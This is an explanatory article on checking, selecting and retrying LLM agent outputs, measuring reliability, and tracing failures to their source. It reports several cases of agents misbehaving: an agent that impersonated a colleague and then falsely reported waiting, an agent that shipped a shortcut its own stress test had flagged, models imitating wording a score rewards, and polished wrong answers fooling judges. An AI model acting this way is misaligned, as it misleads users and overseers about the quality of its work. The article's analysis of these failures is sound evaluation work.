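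Real judges fall well short of this because the same wrong answers fool many of them. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that a third of them got past at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of using one raised the share of wrong answers that passed from 50.7% to 53.4% and hardly changed the final results. But on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine calls raised the success rate by 1.2 points when the system had 4 attempts to choose from and by 4.8 points when it had 64. Developers therefore have to test whether extra judge calls help on their particular task.

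### Revising instead of starting again

Many products return rejected work to the agent for revision, which saves effort but can also spoil work that was right. If each revision fixes a share α of wrong drafts and breaks a share β of right ones, repeated revision moves the share of right drafts towards

α / (α + β)

If revision corrects 30% of an agent's wrong answers (α) and spoils 10% of its right ones (β), it raises accuracy only when the agent starts below 75%. Revision therefore helps an agent that starts at 50% but harms one that starts at 90%.

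In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested repeated revision with a small model on school mathematics problems. In a favourable setting, five rounds of revision raised the share of right answers from 74% to 87.5%. In a deliberately bad setting, with a mismatched revision prompt, five rounds lowered it from 70% to 12%. In both tests, the loop revised every draft, including those the judge had passed.

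Stopping once most of the judge's votes were favourable prevented nearly all the damage in the bad setting, leaving 69% of answers right. A more elaborate rule, which estimated whether another revision would help, reached 72%. Neither rule was clearly better than keeping the first draft. The harness should at least save earlier drafts, so that it can return to one if a revision makes the answer worse.

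### Choosing among computer-use attempts

Best-of-N suits computer-use agents because the same agent often succeeds in one run and fails in the next. Comparing the runs is hard because each may contain a hundred screenshots, most of them irrelevant to whether the task succeeded.

In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) turn each run into a short account of what changed. For every action, a model receives the screenshot before it, the action itself and a screenshot taken three seconds later. If the action is a click, the harness marks its location on the first screenshot and adds an enlarged view of the same area from the second. The model then writes what the action did, such as whether a click on "Save" saved the file. The judge receives these accounts with each run's first and last screenshots, and picks the best run by answering a single multiple-choice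 question.

The table shows the results on OSWorld, the test of desktop tasks, with at most 100 steps per run.

| Agent's model | Attempts | How the judge chose | Tasks solved |
| :- | -: | :- | -: |
| GPT-5 Mini | 1 | No choice | 49.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10 | Scored each run separately | 50.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10 | Compared the accounts | 60.2% |
| GPT-5 | 1 | No choice | 62.6% |
| GPT-5 | 10 | Compared the accounts | 69.9% |
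| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 each | Compared the accounts | 72.6% |

Making ten attempts improved results very little when the judge scored each attempt separately. The written accounts also mattered, because a judge that compared only screenshots reached 56.0% with GPT-5 Mini's runs.

Adding more models makes it more likely that at least one attempt is right, but the judge may still choose a wrong one. With four attempts per task, two each from GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, at least one was right on 79.1% of tasks, and the judge's choice was right on 71.6%. With one attempt from each of four models, including the weaker GPT-5 Mini, the first figure rose to 80.5% but the second fell to 68.4%.

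On the 159 tasks where GPT-5 had produced both right and wrong runs, the judge picked a right one 78.4% of the time, according to OSWorld's scripts. The researchers reviewed the 35 apparent mistakes by hand and raised the accuracy to 92.8%, because the scripts had rejected some valid solutions. They don't report reviewing the choices the scripts had approved, some of which may also have been wrong, so 92.8% is probably too high.

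Each run cost $0.72 on average, and the final comparison of ten runs cost 3 cents. Nearly all the cost of best-of-N therefore comes from attempts that the harness discards. *Agent Alpha* (2026) criticises this design because the agent can't use what it learns in one run to improve another. Its agent instead searches a tree of possible actions, so it can return to an earlier point and try another branch.

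Newer agents now score higher than this in a single run, so selection has fewer failures to fix.

### Attempts on real accounts

An agent that makes ten attempts at ordering a laptop could place ten orders. OSWorld avoids this by starting every run from a saved copy of a virtual machine, as *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes. But the copy doesn't include outside services such as the supplier's ordering system, and Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues warn that separate machines can still interfere with one another through shared email, cloud storage or shopping carts.

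For such tasks, the harness can let the agents repeat only the steps that have no outside effect. Several agents could compare laptops and each draft an order with the model, address and total. The judge would pick one, the user would approve it, and a single agent would place it. That agent has to compare the live checkout page with the approved order before it pays, because the price may have changed. Retries also have to be limited to the steps before payment, because another attempt after a wrong payment would only add a second payment.

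A judge with tools can cause side effects too. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) restricts its checking agent to read-only actions, such as opening a file or a web page. Several checks can then run one after another on the same machine without restoring a saved copy each time, which is slow, or replaying the agent's actions, which is unreliable.

### When the winner only looks best

Picking the highest score favours right work, but it also favours work that the judge overrates. Suppose 30% of attempts are right, 65% are wrong and get low scores, and 5% are wrong but so polished that the judge scores them above right work. The winner is right if no attempt is a polished error and at least one is right, which has the probability

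0.95^N − 0.65^N

| Attempts (N) | Winner is right |
| -: | -: |
| 1 | 30% |
| 5 | 66% |
| 10 | 59% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 50 | 8% |

When a judge picks the best of several attempts, extra attempts at first supply the right answer, but later ones mainly supply wrong answers that look convincing. Retrying doesn't become less accurate in this way on a single task, because it stops at the first attempt that passes instead of looking for the most impressive one.

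*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall in experiments with ordinary best-of-N on a set of school mathematics problems. In Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues' comparison, the judge that scored each computer-use run separately did slightly better with about four attempts than with ten. Even their better judge tended to prefer runs with more to describe. In four of its 12 remaining failures, an agent had finished part of the task with code, failed to notice, and overwritten the result by clicking through the program. The judge preferred the long account of that clicking to the short account of a run that had done everything in one step with code.

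The same scoring method can work well on one task and poorly on another. Iyengar found that choosing the answer with the highest combined score from several models gave 86% to 93% accuracy on mathematics problems, compared with about 81% for pass-or-fail judges. On GPQA, the same method gave about 43%, less than the 46% to 49% from a single judge call.

Inaccurate scores cause harm when the errors favour some attempts over others. If a judge overrates every attempt by one point, the ranking stays the same, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out. The same paper describes an experiment by Wahi in which a changed prompt raised a score for a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had imitated the wording that the score rewarded, but it was no more precise at identifying defects.

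Putting a gate in front of best-of-N helps only if the gate stops the attempts that the score overrates. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) analyses this combination for unsafe answers. An unsafe answer remains a candidate if the gate wrongly passes it, and can then win if the score overrates it. In the laptop order, a gate might confirm that each offer has 32 gigabytes of memory and a delivery date. If the judge then selects by lowest price, it will still pick the offer that leaves out the tax.

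### When a model reviews its own work

A model that misunderstood a task may misunderstand it again when judging answers to it. Lu and colleagues had models judge their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from models in other families. The gains were smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when they judged answers from other families. The more a model's solutions resembled the judge's own, the more wrong answers the judge accepted.

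This is compatible with the finding that models don't generally prefer their own answers to equally good ones, because a judge can be impartial between good answers and still miss mistakes it would have made itself.

Self-review may also add little because reasoning models already check their work as they go. Models from the Qwen3 family wrote phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Gains were larger on mathematics and logic than on factual questions, because a completed Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, while checking a remembered fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it. All the models were open and had at most 72 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ for the models in current products.

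Hiding the answering model's private reasoning from the judge solves only part of the problem. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), for example, the judge receives only the answer, its supporting claims and a paragraph of argument. But the answering model can still defend a wrong answer persuasively, and a judge that is a copy of that model has the same gaps in its knowledge. It is safer to use a judge from another model family or, where possible, one that gathers its own evidence.

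### Judges that run their own checks

Sun, Chen and colleagues built a judge of that kind in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026). One model call lists what the task requires without seeing the agent's work, so the agent can't narrow the goal to passing the tests it was given. Other calls propose checks, run them on the finished files and review the evidence. Ordinary software then computes the verdict, and a check that couldn't run never counts as a pass.

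The researchers compared a judge that ran checks with one that only read transcripts, using the same small GPT-5.6 model for both. Each judge chose among five attempts at each of 89 command-line tasks. The choice mattered on only 36 tasks, because on the rest the five attempts were all right or all wrong. On those 36, the judge that ran checks picked a correct attempt 30 times and the transcript reader 24 times. Most of the transcript reader's scores lay between 0.45 and 0.55, so tiny differences decided which attempt it chose.

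The comparison somewhat favours the new judge because Sun and colleagues counted a success whenever any attempt tied for first place was correct, and a judge with only a few possible verdicts produces more ties. A user given one of the tied attempts at random would get a correct one less often than the reported success rate.

The judge also helped while the agent was still working. It reported errors as they arose, and if the agent tried to finish without a satisfactory verdict, the judge could send it back up to three times. With the judge, the agent completed 73 of 87 command-line tasks, compared with 63 without it. This took about ten times as long, and the study didn't give the agent without a judge the same amount of computation, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

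### What exact checks can settle

Exact checks can also pass wrong work and reject correct work, although polished or persuasive writing doesn't affect them. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested programs that compare a mathematical answer with a reference. One program rejected half of the equivalent answers in one category. In another test, answers that were off by one passed 16% of the time.

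Sun and colleagues found an incorrect program that had passed its benchmark's official tests. The task was to speed up a standard calculation on small matrices. The agent added a shortcut for two-by-two matrices that can give a wrong answer because of rounding. The correctness tests used only one matrix of each size, and the speed test didn't check the answers. The judge tried 4,083 inputs and found one on which the program failed the condition stated in the task. That matrix contained numbers about 24 orders of magnitude apart, so few users would encounter the fault. But the agent's own stress test had also reported a failure on a two-by-two matrix, and the agent delivered the shortcut anyway.

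Retrying is very effective when the check is exact. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra chains of 16 arithmetic steps. The model made an error in about 5% of steps and, without checks, completed 51 of 100 chains correctly. When software checked the result after every four steps and sent the model back to the last correct result after an error, it completed 99 of another 100 chains correctly. This used the equivalent of about 25 model calls per chain instead of 16.

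#### The C compiler

Anthropic's C compiler project, published in February 2026, relied on exact checks for a much larger job. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. The project's 16 agents had no lead agent and usually picked whichever problem seemed most obvious next, so the tests largely determined what they worked on. Carlini, who ran the project, put most of the effort into these tests and the surrounding tools. Carlini warned that the check had to be "nearly perfect" because otherwise Claude would solve the wrong problem.

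At first each agent could pick a different failing test. This stopped working when the agents began to compile Linux, whose core is one enormous program. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then used GCC, an established compiler, as a reference. The harness compiled most of Linux's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the result worked, the bug was in a file outside that selection. If it failed, the harness could recompile some of the selected files with GCC and try again to narrow down the cause. This let each agent look for a different bug. Some faults appeared only when Claude's compiler handled two particular files together, so the agents also had to search for such pairs.

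Late in the project, new features often broke old ones. Carlini added automated tests as a gate to block any change that broke existing code. The finished compiler passed 99% of the tests in most suites and could build Linux for three kinds of processor.

Most of its weaknesses were in areas these tests did not measure. The programs it produced were slower than those GCC produced with all optimisations turned off. For one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, its output was almost twice the permitted size, so it called GCC instead. A check on whether Linux starts can pass despite both problems. Carlini, who used to look for security holes professionally, was uneasy about programmers releasing software they had never verified themselves just because the tests passed.

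#### Proof checkers

Proof checkers such as Lean come closest to the perfect check. Stroebl and colleagues cite them as verifiers that never pass wrong work. With f at zero, the formula for retrying gives 100% as the share of accepted work that is right, however rarely the agent succeeds. An agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a valid proof on each independent attempt has a 63% chance of finding at least one in 1,000 attempts.

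The checker verifies only that the proof establishes the statement as written. Suppose someone wrote Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean but accidentally required a, b and c to be prime numbers. That version follows from a few lines of school algebra, and Lean would accept its proof just as it accepted the proof of the real theorem. Retrying would make the mistake harder to notice, because the agents would succeed quickly. A person who understands the theorem therefore has to read the final statement and the definitions it uses. These are usually far shorter than the proof, so reading them takes much less work than checking the proof by hand.

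## Measuring the reliability of the whole system and finding the faulty part

Checks and retries can improve individual results, but a developer also needs to know how often the whole system succeeds. The usual measure is an average success rate, which can hide the difference between a reliable system and an unreliable one.

Suppose assistant A succeeds 90% of the time on every task, while assistant B always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest. Both average 90%, but a user of B soon learns which tasks to do by hand, while a user of A has to check everything.

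**pass@k** is the probability that at least one of k runs of the same task succeeds, and **pass^k** is the probability that all k succeed.

| | Average | pass@8 | pass^8 |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| A: succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 90% | almost 100% | 43% |
| B: always succeeds on 90% of tasks | 90% | 90% | 90% |

pass@k suits work with an exact check that can pick out the one good attempt, such as a search for a proof. pass^k suits a job that someone hands over every day and doesn't want to check.

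Estimating pass@k or pass^k requires repeated runs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) estimates pass@k as the share of all possible groups of k observed runs that contain at least one success. The same method works for pass^k if only groups in which every run succeeded are counted. If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs, 20 of the 56 possible groups of three contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is about 36%. Cubing the 75% success rate would give 42%, but that method overestimates pass^3 on average.

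### Current agents over repeated runs

*FinancialAuditBench* (2026) ran 11 models eight times on each of its auditing tasks. The table shows five of them.

| Model | One run succeeds | All eight succeed |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 31% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 18% |

Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash differ in the same way as A and B. Their averages are almost the same, but Gemini has a group of tasks that it nearly always gets right, and Kimi has no such group. Opus 5.5's failures are also concentrated on particular tasks, as GPT-5's were on OSWorld. If all the tasks had been equally hard, Opus 5.5 would have succeeded eight times in a row on only 5% of them.

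Models can rank differently depending on how success is measured. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi K3 solved the most tasks at least once (pass@20, 93.9%), but it solved only 17.6% in all 20 runs (pass^20). GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by average success but second by pass^20, at 46.9%.

A newer model isn't always more consistent, either. On *Incident-Arena* (2026), GPT-6 Sol succeeded slightly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol (39% against 37%), but its pass^5 was lower (10% against 14%). With only 20 tasks, both differences could be due to chance.

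### Reliability beyond the success rate

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed from aviation and nuclear engineering to define 12 measures in four groups:

- Consistency: does the agent get the same result, in a similar way and at a similar cost, each time?
- Robustness: does it still work when a tool fails, a data format changes or the user words the request differently?
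- Predictability: does its stated confidence match its success?
- Safety: how often does it break a rule, and how much harm follows?

One measure of consistency of outcome is the average of (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the success rate on each task. Assistant A scores 0.64 and assistant B scores 1. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate.

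The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA and on 26 customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. Reliability improved only slightly in that time, much less than accuracy, and it barely improved on GAIA. Most models handled random tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers rephrased the instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

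Newer models' stated confidence matched their accuracy better on average. On GAIA, though, it was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which users need to decide which answers to check. These results come from two benchmarks, each run with one harness, and a different harness could change them.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score, because an average would hide the disasters caused by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time. They also argue that the required reliability depends on who acts on the output. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks can be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but may be unacceptable when it acts alone.

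### The laptop order in numbers

A developer who has measured each part of the laptop system can estimate the reliability of the whole. Suppose each of the three supplier searches is right 95% of the time, the merging is right 98% of the time, and filling in the form takes 40 steps that are each 99.8% reliable. If errors are independent and any one of them spoils the order, the same multiplication as in the tool loop gives

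0.95³ × 0.98 × 0.998⁴⁰ ≈ 78%

A judge then passes 90% of right orders (s = 0.9) and 20% of wrong ones (f = 0.2). The system places a right order 70% of the time and a wrong one 4.5% of the time, so about 94% of the orders it places are right. It holds back the remaining 26%, which a person has to deal with.

The next table halves one error rate at a time.

| Change | Right order placed | Wrong order placed | Held back |
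| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| None | 69.8% | 4.5% | 25.7% |
| Each search wrong 2.5% of the time, not 5% | 75.5% | 3.2% | 21.3% |
| Merging wrong 1% of the time, not 2% | 70.5% | 4.3% | 25.2% |
| Each form step wrong 0.1% of the time, not 0.2% | 72.7% | 3.9% | 23.5% |
| Judge rejects 5% of right orders, not 10% | 73.7% | 4.5% | 21.8% |
| Judge passes 10% of wrong orders, not 20% | 69.8% | 2.2% | 28.0% |

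Improving the searches adds the most correct orders, because three searches that are each 95% reliable cause more failures than 40 form steps that are each 99.8% reliable. Making the judge stricter prevents the most wrong orders. If holding back an order does no harm, the stricter judge is the better choice only when a wrong order does at least about six times as much harm as a correct one does good.

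Correlated errors make a vote less reliable, but they help when every part has to be right, because the errors fall on fewer orders. If the three searches always succeed or fail together, all three are right 95% of the time instead of 86%, and the share of correct orders before judging rises from 78% to 86%.

Correlation between the agents' errors and the judge's is much more harmful. Suppose half of the wrong orders leave out the sales tax, and the judge, which never sees the checkout page, passes 90% of those. Wrong orders then rise from 4.5% to 12.3%, and only 85% of the orders placed are right.

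Errors can also recur from one order to the next. If a system places 70% of laptop orders correctly on average, its chance of placing eight separate orders correctly is 6% if the runs are independent and 70% if they all succeed or fail together. The average alone doesn't show where in that range the system lies.

The calculation also leaves out faults in how the parts fit together, such as the missing tax in the original laptop order or the ethical judgement that some models lost in teams. It is therefore a good way to decide what to improve, but measuring the system's reliability requires complete runs.

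### Tracing a failure back to its source

Running the whole system shows that something is wrong but not where. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was located. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Anyone who read only the end of the trace would have thought that the colleague was slow to answer.

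A developer usually works backwards from the wrong result, asking at each step where the bad information came from. In the laptop order, the developer traces the error from the form to the recommendation, then to the report that left out tax, and finally to the assignment, which had no instruction to include it.

Which of these steps is at fault depends on how fault is defined. A common definition is the **decisive error**, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Here, that is the lead agent's assignment. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the point at which failure became inevitable. By that definition, the judge would be at fault if its job had included checking the tax. Even with an agreed definition, the paper's experts, who labeled runs independently, agreed only moderately on the step (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement)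 and somewhat more on the agent (0.72).

The trace has to record what each agent received as well as what it wrote. Chen and colleagues store each step's full input, output and tool results, along with the agents' prompts, the list of tools and the system's design. On their 220 failed runs, an agent that searched these records correctly identified the faulty step 30% of the time, compared with 17% without the inputs and the description of the system.

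Similarly, users of Anthropic's Claude Research complained that its agents missed obvious information, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether the cause was bad search queries, poor sources or failing tools until it added full tracing. To protect privacy, the company monitors the pattern of agents' decisions without reading the conversations.

### How well models find the fault

Reading long traces is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failures from 127 systems in a dataset called Who&When and labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. They tried showing a model the whole trace at once, showing it one step at a time until it found an error, and repeatedly asking it which half contained the error. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying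 the step.

Newer methods, such as *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), do better. *DeFA* first has a model map which steps use information from which earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one failed run, an agent retrieved a table of films, another overlooked *Demon Slayer* in it, and the final answer was five films instead of six. The map connects these three steps, and comparing the table with the later agent's output reveals the mistake.

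The table compares methods that all use the model GLM-5.2. The last two columns come from *Who&When Pro*, a newer collection of failures made by replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting a known error.

| Method | Who&When, agent | Who&When, step | Pro, agent | Pro, step |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Whole trace at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| One step at a time | 46.7% | 27.2% | 66.3% | 69.0% |
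| Repeated halving | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.7% | 64.3% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The higher scores on Pro may mean that inserted errors are easier to spot than natural ones. *VERSE* (2026) also suggests this. Its diagnosing model identified the exact step for 36.9% of inserted faults, but its top choice matched a step flagged by people in only 22.6% of natural failures. The model was much better at identifying the kind of fault. For inserted faults, the correct kind was among its candidates 98.7% of the time, which may be enough to tell a developer what to look for.

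High accuracy can also be misleading. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) shows that on one set of retail tasks, always picking the last step as the faulty one is right 96% of the time, because that step is usually the one labeled faulty.

#### Replaying the run with one step changed

A diagnosis is more convincing if acting on it repairs the run. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests this in a simulated online retailer whose exact state can be restored at any point. A model reads a failed run and proposes a replacement for one action. The software restores the state just before that action and carries out the replacement, and the original agent continues from there five times. The software then does the same with the original action, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try anyway. The score is the difference between the two success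 rates.

Among 13 models tested on 62 failures averaging 66 steps, Grok 4.7 did best, raising the success rate by 51 points. GPT-6 Astra raised it by 43 and Claude Fable 5.1 by 36, although the Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Blaming the last step didn't work here, as GPT-6.1 Sol lost 17 points when it had to change the final action instead of choosing which step to change.

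Preventing a failure was also harder than explaining one. When GPT-6.1 Sol watched the same 62 runs as they unfolded and could replace one action before it took effect, the improvement it produced fell from 45 points to 31. It tended to step in early and make the agent read another document, so the agent could still repeat its mistake later.

Few developers can restore a supplier's website to an earlier moment, so replay works best on test copies of a system.

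#### When no agent is at fault

A method that attributes every failure to an agent will miss faults in the harness. Wang and colleagues searched the raw Who&When traces and found that in 26 of 58 runs from one system, a content filter had stopped the lead agent. The harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. In most of these runs, the dataset's labels attribute the failure to one of the other agents, so a developer who followed them would have rewritten the wrong prompt.

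*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends changing only one of the agent, the harness and the environment at a time and checking whether the failure changes too. If a different model fails in the same way in the same harness, the harness is more likely to be the cause. The guide also recommends treating a model's diagnosis as a proposal and having a person make the final judgment.

Wang and colleagues also had Claude read 95 failed runs in full. The original fault typically appeared less than a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the trace contained evidence of the error before the run failed, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but none of the responses removed the error. These percentages are approximate because a model made the judgements. They suggest that many systems already collect the evidence needed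 to catch errors but lack a part designed to act on it.

### Why a measurement expires

A success rate describes one combination of model, prompts, tools and machines. Changing any of them can affect the rate, even when the change seems unrelated to the task. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points on a coding benchmark between the setups with the most and the least computing resources.

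Anthropic found that small changes to a lead agent can unpredictably alter how its subagents behave, so a developer who edits the lead agent's prompt also has to retest the subagents. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* also warns that saved instructions often contain corrections that an earlier model needed but that can hold back a newer one.

The model can change in the middle of a conversation. When Claude Fable 5's safeguards flag a request as possible misuse involving cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. In Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, the user receives a notice, and the chat stays with Opus 4.8 from then on. Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards sometimes flag harmless requests. If they wrongly flagged 1% of messages, 26% of 30-message chats would end on Opus 4.8. A success rate measured on Fable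 5 alone would therefore be least accurate for the longest jobs.

Rerouting can also happen by accident. In September 2025 Anthropic published a post-mortem of three faults that had made Claude's answers worse over the previous weeks. One fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a longer context window. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine load-balancing change raised this to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some users were affected much more than others because later messages from the same user tended to go to the same server.

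Anthropic's tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The three faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so users' complaints seemed contradictory. An average over all users would have shown a small dip even while the assistant was nearly unusable for some of them.

#### Gradual rollouts

Updates are especially awkward for agents because a run can last for hours. If the developer replaces a tool halfway through, the agent may call it in a way that no longer works. Anthropic therefore updates Claude Research with a rainbow deployment, which keeps the old and new versions running side by side and gradually moves traffic to the new one, so agents don't have to change version during a run.

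A gradual rollout also lets the developer compare the two versions on real requests and return to the old one if the new one does worse. Anthropic began testing Claude Research with about 20 queries, which was enough when a change could raise success from 30% to 80%, but smaller changes take more data to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 78% to 73%, a developer needs about 1,150 runs of each version. If the new version receives 1% of traffic, the developer has to wait for about 115,000 requests in total.

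The comparison works only if each trace records which model answered each call and which versions of the prompts and tools it used. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests even when the developer has changed nothing, because the outside world changes too. A supplier can redesign its checkout page, and an agent that filled in the old form correctly may not find the new "Place order" button.
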